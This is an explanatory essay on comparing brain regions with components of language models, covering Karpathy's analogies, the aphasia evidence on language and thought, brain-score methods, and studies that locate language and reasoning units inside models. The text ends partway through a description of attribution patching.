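# Comparing brain regions with AI systems: what the analogies show about capability, goals and control

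## The brain regions and model parts that are compared

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to produce text by training on very large collections of human writing. Nobody designed them as copies of the brain, but researchers and commentators often explain them by matching their parts to brain regions. They then use these matches to predict what a model can do and whether it could come to want anything.

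In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, which part of human intelligence AI developers had most failed to reproduce. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) Karpathy replied "Just a lot of it" and went through the brain region by region. He likened the transformer, the type of neural network inside most language models, to "some piece of cortical tissue". It can learn patterns from text, audio or video, and the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, is flexible in a similar way. He recalled experiments in which researchers rewired an animal's visual and auditory cortex and the animal still learned. He said the text that newer models write for themselves while working towards an answer was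 "kind of like the prefrontal cortex", and that training by reward did a little of what the basal ganglia do. He saw no obvious counterpart to the hippocampus and doubted that anyone had really replicated the amygdala or a number of other very old structures. He was willing to skip the cerebellum, since it might not matter for thought.

Karpathy called the analogies imperfect, described himself as mostly an engineer, and said he was not sure that anyone should try to build an analogue of a human brain. His list also described AI agents as they were when he made it. He used it to explain why nobody would yet hire one as an intern, and he expected the remaining problems to take about a decade. By February 2026 he was writing that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog.

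In January 2024, Sam's newsletter essay *How LLMs are and are not like the brain* likened the transformer to the association cortices, large areas that encode how things in the world relate to each other, and placed the most prominent of them in the prefrontal and parietal cortex. By this comparison, a language model has had something like a prefrontal cortex from the start, whereas by Karpathy's it acquires one only when it begins to write out its reasoning. Neither writer proposes a test that would decide between the two comparisons.

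### What the regions do, and how anyone knows

Neuroscientists use three main kinds of evidence to assign functions to brain regions. In lesion studies, they examine which abilities people or animals lose after damage to an area. They also record the firing of individual cells with electrodes, and they use imaging, mostly functional MRI, to track changes in blood oxygen that show which areas become more active during a task. Of the three, only lesion studies show that an ability depends on an area, because the activity found by recording or imaging may accompany a task without being essential to it.

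People need the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes, to hold a goal in mind, to plan and to override habits. Psychologists use the term executive function for the abilities that keep behaviour on a goal (working memory, inhibition and switching between rules). Patients with prefrontal damage often go on applying a rule after it has changed. Using electrodes in monkeys, researchers have found prefrontal cells that keep firing while the animal remembers a location.

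Brain imaging distinguishes two further sets of cortical areas. The language network, usually in the left frontal and temporal lobes, responds to language but hardly at all to arithmetic, logic or other demanding tasks. A stroke that damages it can leave a person unable to speak fluently or understand sentences. The multiple demand network, in the frontal and parietal lobes, becomes more active as many kinds of tasks, including mathematics and logic, get harder.

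The basal ganglia, which lie below the cortex, help select actions and thoughts and learn from reward. In Parkinson's disease, patients lose the cells that supply the basal ganglia with dopamine, a chemical messenger, and struggle to start movements. Recordings in monkeys show that dopamine cells fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when an expected reward doesn't arrive.

The hippocampus forms new memories of events quickly. The best-known evidence comes from Henry Molaison, whose surgeon removed much of his hippocampus on both sides of the brain in 1953 to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could still hold a conversation and recall much of his earlier life, but he formed almost no lasting memories of what happened to him afterwards.

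The amygdala learns which situations predict threat, reward and bodily responses; rats with damage there have great trouble learning that a tone signals a shock. The hypothalamus and brainstem, which are evolutionarily old, regulate the body and hold many innate drives. Researchers have learned as much about them from stimulation as from damage, since a weak current in parts of the hypothalamus can make a well-fed animal eat or a calm one attack. Karpathy's list includes these structures only as unnamed "ancient" nuclei, though they are central to arguments about where goals come from. The cerebellum, under the back of the cortex, tunes the timing and accuracy of movement. Neurologists also report subtler effects on language and planning after cerebellar damage, which is a reason to keep the "maybe" in Karpathy's suggestion to leave it out.

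None of these regions works alone. Steffen, Hedges and Matheson (2022) point out in *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* that an emotional response involves the cortex and the brainstem as well as the amygdala. This makes the effects of brain damage harder to interpret. Big Think's *That is not how your brain works* describes cats that had lost sight on one side after damage to the visual cortex. When researchers then cut a connection deep in the midbrain, the cats regained some of that sight and could turn towards moving objects and approach them. Further damage could not have helped if sight depended only on the visual cortex, so the loss had come partly from the first injury's effect on the rest of the circuit.

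### The reptile under the cortex

A list that gives AI systems a cortex but not the "very ancient" parts resembles an older and far more famous idea, the "triune" brain. In the 1960s the neuroscientist Paul MacLean proposed that humans have three brains, which evolution stacked one on top of another. In his account, a reptilian core handled movement and survival, a limbic system added emotion, and the cortex added reason and language. MacLean compared them to "three interconnected biological computers", each with its own intelligence and memory. Anyone who accepts this idea will easily think of a language model as a cortex without the two older brains beneath it.

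Specialists in brain evolution reject MacLean's layered model of the brain. Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen, in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (2020), describe this rejection as unanimous and attribute the model's survival to psychology. They checked 20 introductory psychology textbooks from 2009 to 2017. Fourteen discussed brain evolution, and 12 of those contained at least one error of this kind. They explain that all vertebrates share the same basic brain regions, including structures related to the human cortex, and that all mammals have a prefrontal cortex. Evolution mostly reshapes existing parts, as when bats' forelimbs became wings. Steffen and colleagues make the same point with the elephant's trunk, which is an altered snout rather than a new layer added to one. They also object to how MacLean divided functions between layers. His emotional layer included the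 hippocampus, which mainly handles memory, and emotion and thought interact too closely to be assigned to separate layers.

The criticism of MacLean's theory concerns the order in which the brain's parts appeared and their supposed independence. It does not weaken the evidence that the hypothalamus drives eating or that the hippocampus stores events, so the argument that language models lack anything like a hypothalamus can still be made without MacLean's theory. The criticism does refute the assumption that the "upper" brain would carry on as before if the "lower" brain were removed.

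### The parts of a language model

The transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position in the text draw on earlier positions. The model then outputs a probability for each possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Training sets them, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. The context window is the text that the model can take into account at one time, such as the conversation so far and any documents the user has pasted in. Karpathy compares knowledge in the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the contents of the context window to working memory. Patel quantified the difference for a version of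 Llama 3, an openly available model from Meta. Its weights hold about 0.07 bits for each token of training text, while each token in the context window takes up about 320 kilobytes of temporary storage, roughly 35 million times as much. These figures don't directly measure understanding, but they fit the common experience that a model that is vague about a book answers much better once the relevant chapter is in its context window.

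Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text. Post-training then uses examples and rewards to turn it into an assistant or agent. Models with suitable post-training write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, which is text a model produces for itself while working towards an answer. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, the report of a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) write that biological learning runs on many time scales, from seconds to a lifetime, while a language model has only two: a long, expensive pretraining and a fast phase of use that leaves the weights unchanged.

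An agent also needs ordinary software around the model. This software sends the model a task, carries out the actions the model writes down (such as a web search or a change to a file), puts the results into the context window and calls the model again. It can also save notes to disk and load them in a later session, so whether "the AI" remembers last week can depend on whether the term means only the weights or the whole system, including the software and saved notes.

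Karpathy's list matches brain regions with different kinds of things: a network design (the transformer), a kind of text (the reasoning trace) and a training procedure (learning from reward). The match between the basal ganglia and reward training is loose, because a person's basal ganglia are active all day, whereas reward training has normally ended before the public can use a model. In the usual design, the rewards have already changed the weights by then, and no reward module runs while the model is writing, although Sam describes one that adjusts the choice of each word. Fellous and colleagues also see a resemblance between reward training and the basal ganglia with their dopamine supply. The learning rules are similar, but the two are not the same kind of component.

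### Four things "similar" can mean

Much disagreement about these comparisons comes from the word "similar", which can refer to behaviour, internal activity, the effects of removing a part, or origin and training.

Two systems behave similarly if they give the same answers, and ideally make the same mistakes, on the same tests. This is the easiest kind of similarity to check, but it reveals the least about how the systems work internally.

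Researchers can compare internal activity by giving the same sentences to a person in a scanner and to a model, then measuring how well the model's activity predicts the brain's. A good prediction shows that both carry related information, though they may use it differently or hardly use it at all.

Removing a part gives better evidence of what it does. Ablation, which means switching off or replacing chosen units in a model, is the counterpart of a brain lesion. If losing certain units ruins a model's grammar but spares its arithmetic, as some strokes do in people, then the units and the damaged brain region match in function, although the cats with the cut midbrain are a reason for caution here too.

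In *The space of minds* (November 2025), Karpathy argues that animals and language models differ most deeply in their origin and training. Natural selection shaped animals to survive and reproduce in a world where failing at any task can mean death. Language models are shaped by imitating human text, by rewards for solving set problems, and by selection for what users like. He expects this to make models more uneven than animals, excellent at some tasks and poor at closely related ones. But he also calls pretraining a "crappy evolution" because, like evolution, it supplies a starting point for later learning. Patel objected that the human genome, at about three gigabytes, is far too small to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution must pass on a way of learning, whereas pretraining passes on the knowledge itself. Karpathy granted that the point was subtle, but answered that pretraining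 both stores knowledge and builds internal circuits that let the model learn from its context window. If he is right, pretraining resembles evolution in providing a way of learning, but differs in also providing knowledge.

Similarity in one of these respects does not guarantee similarity in the others, and how much that matters depends on the question. We can find out whether a model can do a certain kind of arithmetic by testing it, with little need to know how it works inside. To predict how it will act in a situation that no test has covered, we have to rely on what is known about its internal workings and training. Karpathy's list offers little help with such predictions because it is based on broad resemblances in flexibility, purpose and learning, not on measurements of activity or of the effects of removing parts.

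### From a match to a prediction

People use comparisons between brain regions and model parts to predict what a model can do in two ways. The argument from a counterpart is that the model can do what a brain region does because it has something like that region. The argument from a missing part is that the model can't do what the region does because it has nothing like it.

Flight shows how each can fail. A bird that loses its flight feathers cannot fly, but bats and aeroplanes fly without feathers. UC Davis' *New Research by Krubitzer Lab Finds Bat Brains are Organized for Echolocation* describes bat wings as membranes that spread across the "fingers" of the forelimb. A naturalist who knew only birds might wrongly extend the finding about feathers to everything that flies. Ostriches are an example of the opposite failure, since they have feathers and wings but cannot fly.

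An AI system therefore does not necessarily have an ability just because one of its parts resembles a brain region that supports it. For the comparison to justify that conclusion, the part has to share whatever it is about the region that produces the ability, which similar behaviour on a few tests or a shared label cannot establish. The system also needs the other components that the ability depends on. The prefrontal cortex works with the basal ganglia, the hippocampus and many other regions, so a faithful copy of it in isolation might plan very little. Finally, the part has to work well enough. A reasoning trace may well serve the same purpose as prefrontal planning and still lose track of a long project.

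The argument from a missing part requires that R be the only way to get the function. Lesions can show only that human brains, as they are built, need R for it. The argument must also establish that nothing else in the system does R's job, including units spread through the network and the software around it. The function must also be specific. "Memory" covers recalling a fact, recalling a conversation and knowing how to ride a bicycle, and Molaison, who lost the ability to retain new events, could still learn new motor skills.

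A sounder version of the comparison starts from what the function requires rather than from the organ. Anything that flies on wings, whether a bird, a bat or an aircraft, has to push enough air downwards to hold up its weight. Similarly, a system that is to recall on Friday what happened on Monday needs a record that changed on Monday and lasted until Friday. Fixed weights do not meet this requirement, but notes that an agent saves and reloads partly do. Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, mentions such files as a form of learning that uses text instead of weights. "No hippocampus" was therefore a fair description of a gap in the models, but a poor guide to whether developers could fill it by other means.

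The brain can still be a useful model for AI. *The Human Brain vs the Chatbot Brain* (Psychiatric Times, 2026) notes that bird wings influenced the shape of aeroplanes because the shape mattered to flight. Fellous and colleagues similarly want AI engineers to borrow from the hippocampus or the cerebellum only when they have a concrete hypothesis about what the structure contributes, not to copy it for its own sake. Karpathy writes that language models may become more animal-like with further training, or may end up being to animals what planes are to birds.

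The argument from a missing part can also be used to reassure people that a language model has no drives because it has no hypothalamus. As before, this assumes that the missing part is necessary, in this case that only a hypothalamus or something very like it can give a system drives. Karpathy's description of training casts doubt on that premise. He says that reward training leaves models with an "innate urge" to guess what the task is and collect its rewards, and that selection by user ratings makes them crave approval. His language is figurative, and how far reward in training works like reward in a brain is a separate question. But the tendencies he describes would come from training alone, without a body to regulate.

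## Is a language model like the language area or like the whole cortex?

If a language model resembles the brain's language network, it should become fluent but remain poor at reasoning, because people reason mostly with other parts of the brain. If it resembles the cortex in general, as in Karpathy's comparison to a "piece of cortical tissue", enough training should give it almost any ability for which suitable data exist.

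### People who reason without language

The most direct evidence that reasoning and language are separate comes from global aphasia, in which brain damage, usually from a stroke, destroys nearly all of a person's ability to speak and understand speech. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues reviewed studies of patients who had kept only a small set of words in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023). Some of these patients could still play chess, solve arithmetic problems, reason about cause and effect and handle complicated social situations. Even one adult who can calculate without grammar shows that adult calculation doesn't need grammar. Patients who lose both abilities provide much less evidence, because a large stroke often damages neighbouring areas that do different jobs.

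Brain imaging of healthy people supports the same conclusion. Researchers first find each person's language areas with a localizer, which here compares brain activity while the person reads sentences with activity while they read lists of made-up words. Those areas hardly respond when the same person solves arithmetic or logic problems, reads computer code, or works out what somebody else believes.

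Code, like arithmetic and logic, engages the multiple demand network instead, even when the problem is put in words. Mahowald and colleagues also cite patient studies in which greater damage to this network went with lower scores on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. This suggests that reasoning depends on the network. People with semantic dementia, a degenerative disease, can go on speaking while they forget facts such as that pumpkins are usually orange, and they fail on such facts even when tested with pictures.

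All this evidence comes from adult brains. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that two abilities can use different mechanisms in an adult even if they didn't develop separately. Mahowald and colleagues themselves report that children who gain access to a language late also learn to reason about other people late, and that adults' knowledge of specific number words predicts how well they can represent exact numbers. Language may therefore help people develop abilities that later work without it.

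Mahowald and colleagues use the human evidence to distinguish two kinds of language skill. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. A speaker needs it to choose "are" in "The keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet are on the table", where a singular noun comes right before the verb. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language in the world, which draws on reasoning, factual knowledge, memory of earlier events and an understanding of other people. In one of their examples, models showed formal competence by recognising the correct form of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", but had trouble with the functional task of inferring that if the syntax is better, the semantics must be better too.

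Mahowald and colleagues judged that models had largely mastered formal competence in English. One model trained on about as many words as a child might hear scored 86 per cent on BLiMP, a test of grammatical judgement on which people score 89. Functional competence was less consistent. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could add two-digit numbers but struggled with three-digit ones, and its successor GPT-4 still failed on large numbers. They concluded that predicting the next word teaches formal competence but not necessarily functional competence.

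### From a separate network to a limit on machines

In 2024, the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko, who had also worked on that review, published *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* in Nature with Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson. They argued from the aphasia evidence that complex thought does not require language. They also argued that language has the features expected of an efficient code for passing on information, and that its great contribution has been to transmit knowledge between people and generations.

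Benjamin Riley, founder of Cognitive Resonance, applied this research to AI in a November 2025 essay for The Verge. He wrote that "human thinking is largely independent of human language", in a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *'AI Can't Think'*. He saw little reason to expect that better modelling of language would produce an intelligence equal to ours. Futurism's *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent* made the claim stronger in its headline and presented the argument as bad news for companies that hope to reach AGI with their present designs.

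Some neuroscientists draw similar conclusions. Terrence Sejnowski, a co-author of the workshop report by Fellous and colleagues, cites Fedorenko's work there and writes that current models have "exceptional language but rudimentary reasoning abilities". He calls transformers a good first step and suggests adding a body and connections that change quickly enough to sustain a train of thought. Michael Stryker, another participant, finds it naive to expect correlations among words to yield what evolution built into brains with many specialised areas, and he says that language models have no model of the world. The report's introduction says that they seem to have one, but acknowledges that not everyone agrees.

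Riley starts from the finding that people reason outside the language network, and infers that language models, because they learn language, learn only what that network does. This argument uses "language" in two senses. In studies of the brain, the word means the processing of words and sentences, but in a description of training data it means text, and people use far more than their language areas to write a proof or a repair manual. *The Larger Language Mistake*, a blog post in reply to Riley, also disputes his use of Fedorenko's findings to rule out thought in systems built on language.

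Unlike Riley, Mahowald and colleagues write that models that learn from language could achieve functional competence, because people put much of their knowledge and reasoning into words. They use the brain as a guide to design, suggesting that models would probably need or benefit from separate mechanisms for the two kinds of competence. The MIT McGovern Institute's *Researchers reveal roadmap for AI innovation in brain and language learning* (2024) also presents the brain's organization as a possible blueprint for AI. It quotes Anna Ivanova, one of the review's two lead authors, as saying that the brain has "a language processing module and separate modules for reasoning".

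### One learning rule for the whole cortex

The comparison with general cortex goes back to the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle. In the 1950s, he recorded from the cortex of cats and found that the cells in a narrow column through its depth responded to the same kind of touch on the same part of the body. In a 1978 essay, he proposed that such columns carry out the same basic operation throughout the cortex. On this view, cortical tissue is much the same everywhere, and an area becomes visual or auditory because of its connections.

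Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who founded the handheld computer company Palm and later turned to neuroscience, argues in his book *A Thousand Brains* (2021) that all areas of the cortex use the same basic mechanism. He points out that the circuits look very similar in areas for vision, touch and language. The human cortex also expanded within a few million years, which he thinks was too little time for evolution to invent many new mechanisms but enough to make more copies of an existing one. In blind people, the visual cortex takes on other work. People can also write software, which their ancestors never needed to do.

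The experiments that Karpathy recalled are the most striking evidence. Mriganka Sur and colleagues operated on newborn ferrets so that fibres from the eye grew into the part of the thalamus, a relay station in the brain, that normally passes sound signals to the auditory cortex. When the ferrets grew up, cells in their auditory cortex responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. In a later experiment, the researchers rewired only one side of the brain. They trained the ferrets to go to one spout when they heard a sound and to another when they saw a light that the normal side of the brain processed. They then showed the ferrets a light that only the rewired side could process. The ferrets went to the spout for light, so they apparently experienced the signal as visual.

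If the same tissue can learn to see or to hear depending on its input, a single learning rule may be enough for both, and perhaps for mathematics too. People who expect AI to advance mainly through scale similarly reason that once developers have a general enough learning rule, they can add data and computing power instead of designing each ability separately.

There are good reasons to doubt that the cortex is so uniform. The rewired ferrets saw less sharply than normal ones, and the maps in their auditory cortex were less orderly than those in a real visual cortex. Seeing and hearing also both involve finding patterns in sensory input, so the rewiring doesn't show whether the same tissue could learn to plan. Regions differ in anatomy too. Hawkins accepts that some have more of certain cells and that a few have a cell type not found elsewhere. In 2014, Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas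 Dean argued in Science that the cortex probably combines many different elementary operations.

Uniformity would not show that transformers use the cortex's learning rule, either. Hawkins believes that the cortex learns differently from the networks most AI developers train. *The neuroscience of transformers* (König and Negrello, 2026) makes a more detailed case for a resemblance, mapping the operations of a transformer onto a cortical column. A transformer's attention mechanism produces three lists of numbers for each token, called a query, a key and a value. The model multiplies one token's query by the keys of the others, and the results determine how much of each token's value it mixes in.

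König and Negrello treat each column as a token. They propose that the values correspond to the pathway that carries incoming signals from the fourth of the cortex's six layers up to the second and third. The queries correspond to feedback from distant areas to the top layer, and the keys to sideways connections between columns. Cells raise or lower one another's responsiveness in place of the multiplication.

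The paper presents the mapping between transformers and cortical columns as hypothetical, and as neither unique nor anatomically literal. It also lists large differences between the two. A transformer passes information forward through its layers, whereas columns constantly send signals back and forth. The input largely determines a transformer's internal activity, whereas signals from the thalamus may account for only 10 to 15 per cent of the synapses on the cells that receive them. The proposal gives neuroscientists hypotheses to test, but a correspondence between parts would not show that the two systems learn in the same way or can learn the same things.

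The two comparisons are compatible in one respect, because the language network is itself part of the cortex. The first comparison is about what a region does in an adult, and the second is about how tissue learns. If Mountcastle was right, the language areas process language because of their inputs and connections, and similar tissue elsewhere learned to do mathematics. We could then infer little about the limits of the learning rule from how narrow the adult language network is.

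### How researchers score a model against a brain

To score how well a model's activity predicts a brain's, researchers give both the same sentences. For each one, they record the activity at one place in the brain, y, and the activity of many units in the model, which forms one row of a table, X. A method called ridge regression then finds a weight for each unit so that the weighted sum of the units comes as close as possible to the brain's response:

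β = (XᵀX + αI)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here β is the list of weights and I is the identity matrix. The number α keeps the weights small, so that the regression is less likely to fit noise. The researchers then use the weights to predict the brain's response to sentences left out of the fitting, and calculate the correlation between the predicted and recorded responses.

Even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1, because the recordings are noisy and people's brains differ. Researchers therefore estimate the highest correlation a model could reach, called the noise ceiling. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) estimates it by predicting each person's brain activity from everyone else's and extrapolating to an infinitely large group. A model's score is its correlation divided by this ceiling. If a model's predictions correlate with the recordings at 0.32 and the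 ceiling is 0.40, the score is 0.32 / 0.40 = 0.80.

The score of 0.80 is a ratio of correlations, and does not mean that the model does 80 per cent of what the language network does. The share of variation that a prediction accounts for is the square of the correlation, so this model accounts for about 10 per cent of the variation in the raw recordings, or 64 per cent of what the ceiling allows. The regression also fits its own weights, so even a high score shows only that the model and the language network share information.

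The results also depend on the choice of test. In one data set, people read passages on 24 topics. The raw scores of trained models fell by half when AlKhamissi and colleagues tested the regression on entirely new topics rather than on new sentences from topics used to fit it. They rejected another widely used similarity measure because it gave about the same result for real sentences as for random strings of tokens.

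They also found that untrained transformers, with random weights, reached about half the score of trained ones. In a small untrained transformer, they traced most of this score to the components that combine information across the words of a text. Even an average over all the words so far predicted brain activity better than networks that used only the latest word. Part of any brain score may therefore reflect that both the model and the brain accumulate context.

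*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) goes beyond correlation by comparing models stripped of the information that predicts brain activity with control models that kept it. The altered models did worse on tests of syntax, word structure, meaning, discourse and reasoning. The results were inconsistent for models based on GPT-2 on one set of recordings, where the removal had a weaker effect. This is evidence that the information matters to a model's skill with language.

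Popular accounts can claim much more than the measurements support. In an article on a study by AlKhamissi and colleagues, the magazine Foom wrote that links like these support seeing commercial AI as "profoundly brain-like". The study compared models with one brain network and found that the resemblance stopped growing early in training.

### A match that peaks early

AlKhamissi and colleagues used eight models from the Pythia family, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters (weights). Pythia's developers saved copies of each model during training, and the researchers tested 34 of these checkpoints, from the untrained model to the end of training at about 300 billion tokens. In each model, they used the contrast between sentences and made-up words to select 128 units that responded to language. They compared those units with five sets of brain recordings and gave the models two tests of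 grammar and six tests of knowledge and common-sense reasoning.

For roughly the first 128 million tokens of training, the brain scores stayed close to those of an untrained model. They then rose steeply, peaked at around 8 billion tokens and levelled off or declined. Grammar scores followed a similar course and had levelled off by about 4 billion tokens. Scores on knowledge and reasoning tests started to improve later and kept rising long after the brain scores had stopped. Larger models were not reliably more brain-like when the researchers compared equal numbers of units.

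The models also became less like human readers. The researchers compared the probability a model gave each word with how long 180 people took to read it. Early in training, checkpoints that matched these reading times better also matched the brain better, but the relationship faded after about 2 billion tokens. The researchers suggest that by then the models had become better than people at predicting the next word and were using statistical patterns that human readers do not.

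*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) supports the link with grammar with a different measurement. Trained models predict activity in the left half of the brain, where most people process language, better than in the right. This difference emerged between 5 and 13 billion tokens of training, just as the model began to write well-formed prose. It did not follow the model's progress on school mathematics or tests of common sense.

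*Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (Lei, Ge and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that seems to point the other way. The study compared 14 finished models with brain scans of Mandarin speakers listening to *The Little Prince*, and found that models with better task performance also predicted brain activity better. But the task was to pick the correct English translation of a Chinese sentence from five options, which is closer to knowledge of words and sentences than to mathematics. The best model was right about 31 per cent of the time, and several scored below the 20 per cent expected from random guessing. Comparing finished models is also different from following a single model through training. Both findings can be true, but the result from Lei and colleagues is weak evidence that better reasoning makes a model more brain-like.

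The early peak suggests that the language network is a good comparison for what a model learns first but a poor one for what it learns later. This doesn't show that the later abilities resemble the rest of the cortex. AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend comparing those abilities with the multiple demand network and with the areas people use to think about other minds. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) examines the separate question of whether those abilities and grammar rely on different units in a model. The link between brain scores and grammar may also have a simpler explanation, since anything a model learns early and then stops improving at would produce a similar curve. The Pythia models are small by current standards and had no reward training.

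### Mathematics and puzzles in late 2026

Mathematics is a good test of the claim that language models have only language, because people rely on the multiple demand network to do it. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains a set of mathematics problems called FrontierMath, and its hardest tier, Tier 4, consists of research-level questions. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the best model solved about 5 per cent of Tier 4 when Epoch launched it in July 2025. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version with 43 problems, then solved the only one that no AI system had solved before.

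Abstract puzzles are harder to prepare for by reading. In ARC-AGI-3, a player has to work out the rules of small interactive games without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the games in March 2026, it reported a best score of 0.5 per cent among the leading models. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the foundation published in September, reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software around the model, and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the context window. The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair comparison between models. The gap shows how much the result depends on how the whole system keeps track of what has happened so far.

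After these results, Sejnowski's phrase "rudimentary reasoning abilities" no longer fairly describes the best systems, and the general claim that language models cannot reason is very hard to defend. Mahowald and colleagues' narrower claim still stands, because it was about what models learn from predicting words. They warned against crediting word prediction with skills that come from further training. Astra had post-training and writes out its reasoning, so we can't tell from its scores how far pretraining alone would have taken it.

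Current models still fail in important ways. Fellous and colleagues report that even advanced reasoning models can stumble over small changes to a problem that would not trouble a person, although their workshop took place in August 2025. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) describes a more recent test, in which agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 were given the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The agents could write code, which relies on the multiple demand network in people, so their failures don't fit the pattern that the language-area comparison predicts.

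The general-cortex comparison has held up better, but it is also harder to refute, because its supporters can attribute almost any failure to too little data or too small a model. Only a failure that persisted in a large model with ample data would count against it. The amount of data that models need is a better reason for doubt. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who contributed to the report by Fellous and colleagues, notes that children learn language and concepts from a handful of examples, while language models need essentially the whole internet. The gap is smaller for grammar alone, as the model that scored 86 per cent on BLiMP showed. Still, transformers would probably need far less text if they learned in the same way as the cortex.

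### What a text predictor can learn from text

The evidence about where people reason doesn't limit what a text predictor can do, because the predictor has a different task from the human language network. When someone reads "317 × 24 =", their language areas only need to process the words, because the multiple demand network can do the calculation. A language model in pretraining has no other network to do it, and must still predict what comes next, which in a correct worked example is 7608. A model that has learned only what sums look like will produce a plausible number and usually be wrong, so training favours any change in the weights that makes the right answer more likely. The model could memorise the answers to common sums, but there are far too many possible sums to memorise them all.

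Prediction can therefore lead a model to learn things that the human language network never has to learn. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) gives an example from conversation. People often have to infer what a speaker means from what the speaker leaves unsaid, and some researchers have thought that learning language requires already having this skill. Models start without it and acquire some of it while learning to produce text.

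*Language and Thought* (2025) argues more generally that models have shown that strong powers of inference can be learned from language alone. This makes it more plausible that language contains many of the abstractions people reason with, such as the division of the world into objects, agents and causes. But the essay warns against drawing conclusions about people from this, because humans doubtless learn many of the same abstractions without language. A model's success therefore doesn't show that human thought depends on words. Likewise, the aphasia evidence doesn't show that a model's reasoning must come from something other than language.

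The limits of a text predictor depend on what the text contains and how well training extracts it. Mahowald and colleagues point out that people seldom write down what everyone knows, so common sense appears in text less often than its importance would suggest. Some knowledge may hardly be put into words at all. In the report by Fellous and colleagues, the neuroscientist Joseph Paton asks how a language model could grasp the meaning of "grasp" if it has never grasped anything. Developers can try to fill such gaps with images, video or robots, and testing the resulting models would show how much the missing experience had mattered.

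## Separate networks for language and reasoning inside language models

A language model that learns arithmetic from text learns it in the same network as grammar. Training could make both skills depend on the same neurons or give each its own, much as language and mathematics occupy different areas of the human cortex. The developers of ordinary transformers don't specify which. Several groups have searched trained models for this separation, mostly with methods adapted from neuroscience, and their results conflict.

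### From brain localizers to model localizers

The language areas lie in slightly different places in different people, so neuroscientists find them in each person with a localizer, such as a comparison of brain responses to sentences and to made-up words. Both conditions involve looking at letters, so the visual areas respond about equally and drop out of the comparison. For the multiple demand network, researchers can compare hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. To find the theory of mind network, which people use to reason about what others think, they compare stories about a person whose belief has become false with stories about a photograph that has gone out of date. Both kinds of story require the reader to keep an outdated record apart from the facts, but only the belief stories require reasoning about what someone thinks.

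In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) applied the method to 18 language models. They identified each model's language units by comparing its responses to sentences and to made-up words, then set those units to zero and tested the model again. Language performance fell much further than when they zeroed randomly chosen units. But on the study's project page, AlKhamissi and Tuckute (2025) report that switching off units found with the multiple demand localizer affected mathematical reasoning in only some models. Results for the theory of mind units were also mixed.

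*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* disputes even the result for language. A few units in a language model have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. A method that looks for large differences in activity is likely to select these units whatever their function, and merely storing their values less precisely can ruin a model's performance. Setting them to zero may therefore severely impair the model without revealing anything about language. Randomly chosen units are a weak control because they will include few of these outliers.

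### Choosing neurons by their effect on the answer

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) selected neurons by their influence on the model's answer rather than by their activity alone. One co-author is Evelina Fedorenko, whose work on language and thought Riley had used to argue against machine intelligence.

The researchers assembled 46 tasks in four domains, each of which relies mainly on a different network in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), reasoning about the physical world, and social reasoning. They matched tasks to networks partly by judgement, because many of these exact tasks have not been tested on people in a brain scanner. Each task consists of minimal pairs, which are two nearly identical problems with different answers. A language pair contrasts "the key is"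 with "the keys are". A physical pair contrasts charcoal, which absorbs the light of a torch, with a steel blade, which reflects it. A social pair contrasts the joy of someone who has just won a competition with the sadness of someone who has just lost it.

The study used six openly available models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, all released in 2024 or early 2025. The models averaged between 81 and 85 per cent in each domain, and the analysis included only pairs in which the model got both problems right.

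Each transformer layer has a second stage, after attention, that processes each token separately. The neurons in this study are the units in the middle of that stage, and the six models each have between 1.3 and 2.5 million of them. To test whether one of these neurons matters when a model computes 86 + 15, we could run the model on that sum, replace the neuron's activation with its value for 86 + 16, and see whether the answer moves from 101 towards 102. Testing every neuron this way would take millions of runs.

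Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. The researchers run the model on both sums and record every neuron's activation. They then take the scores that the model gives to the two answers and subtract the score for 102 from the score for 101. A single backward pass through the network, the same kind of calculation that developers use in training, yields a gradient for each neuron, which is the rate at which this difference changes as the neuron's activation changes. The last step is a multiplication:

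attribution = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

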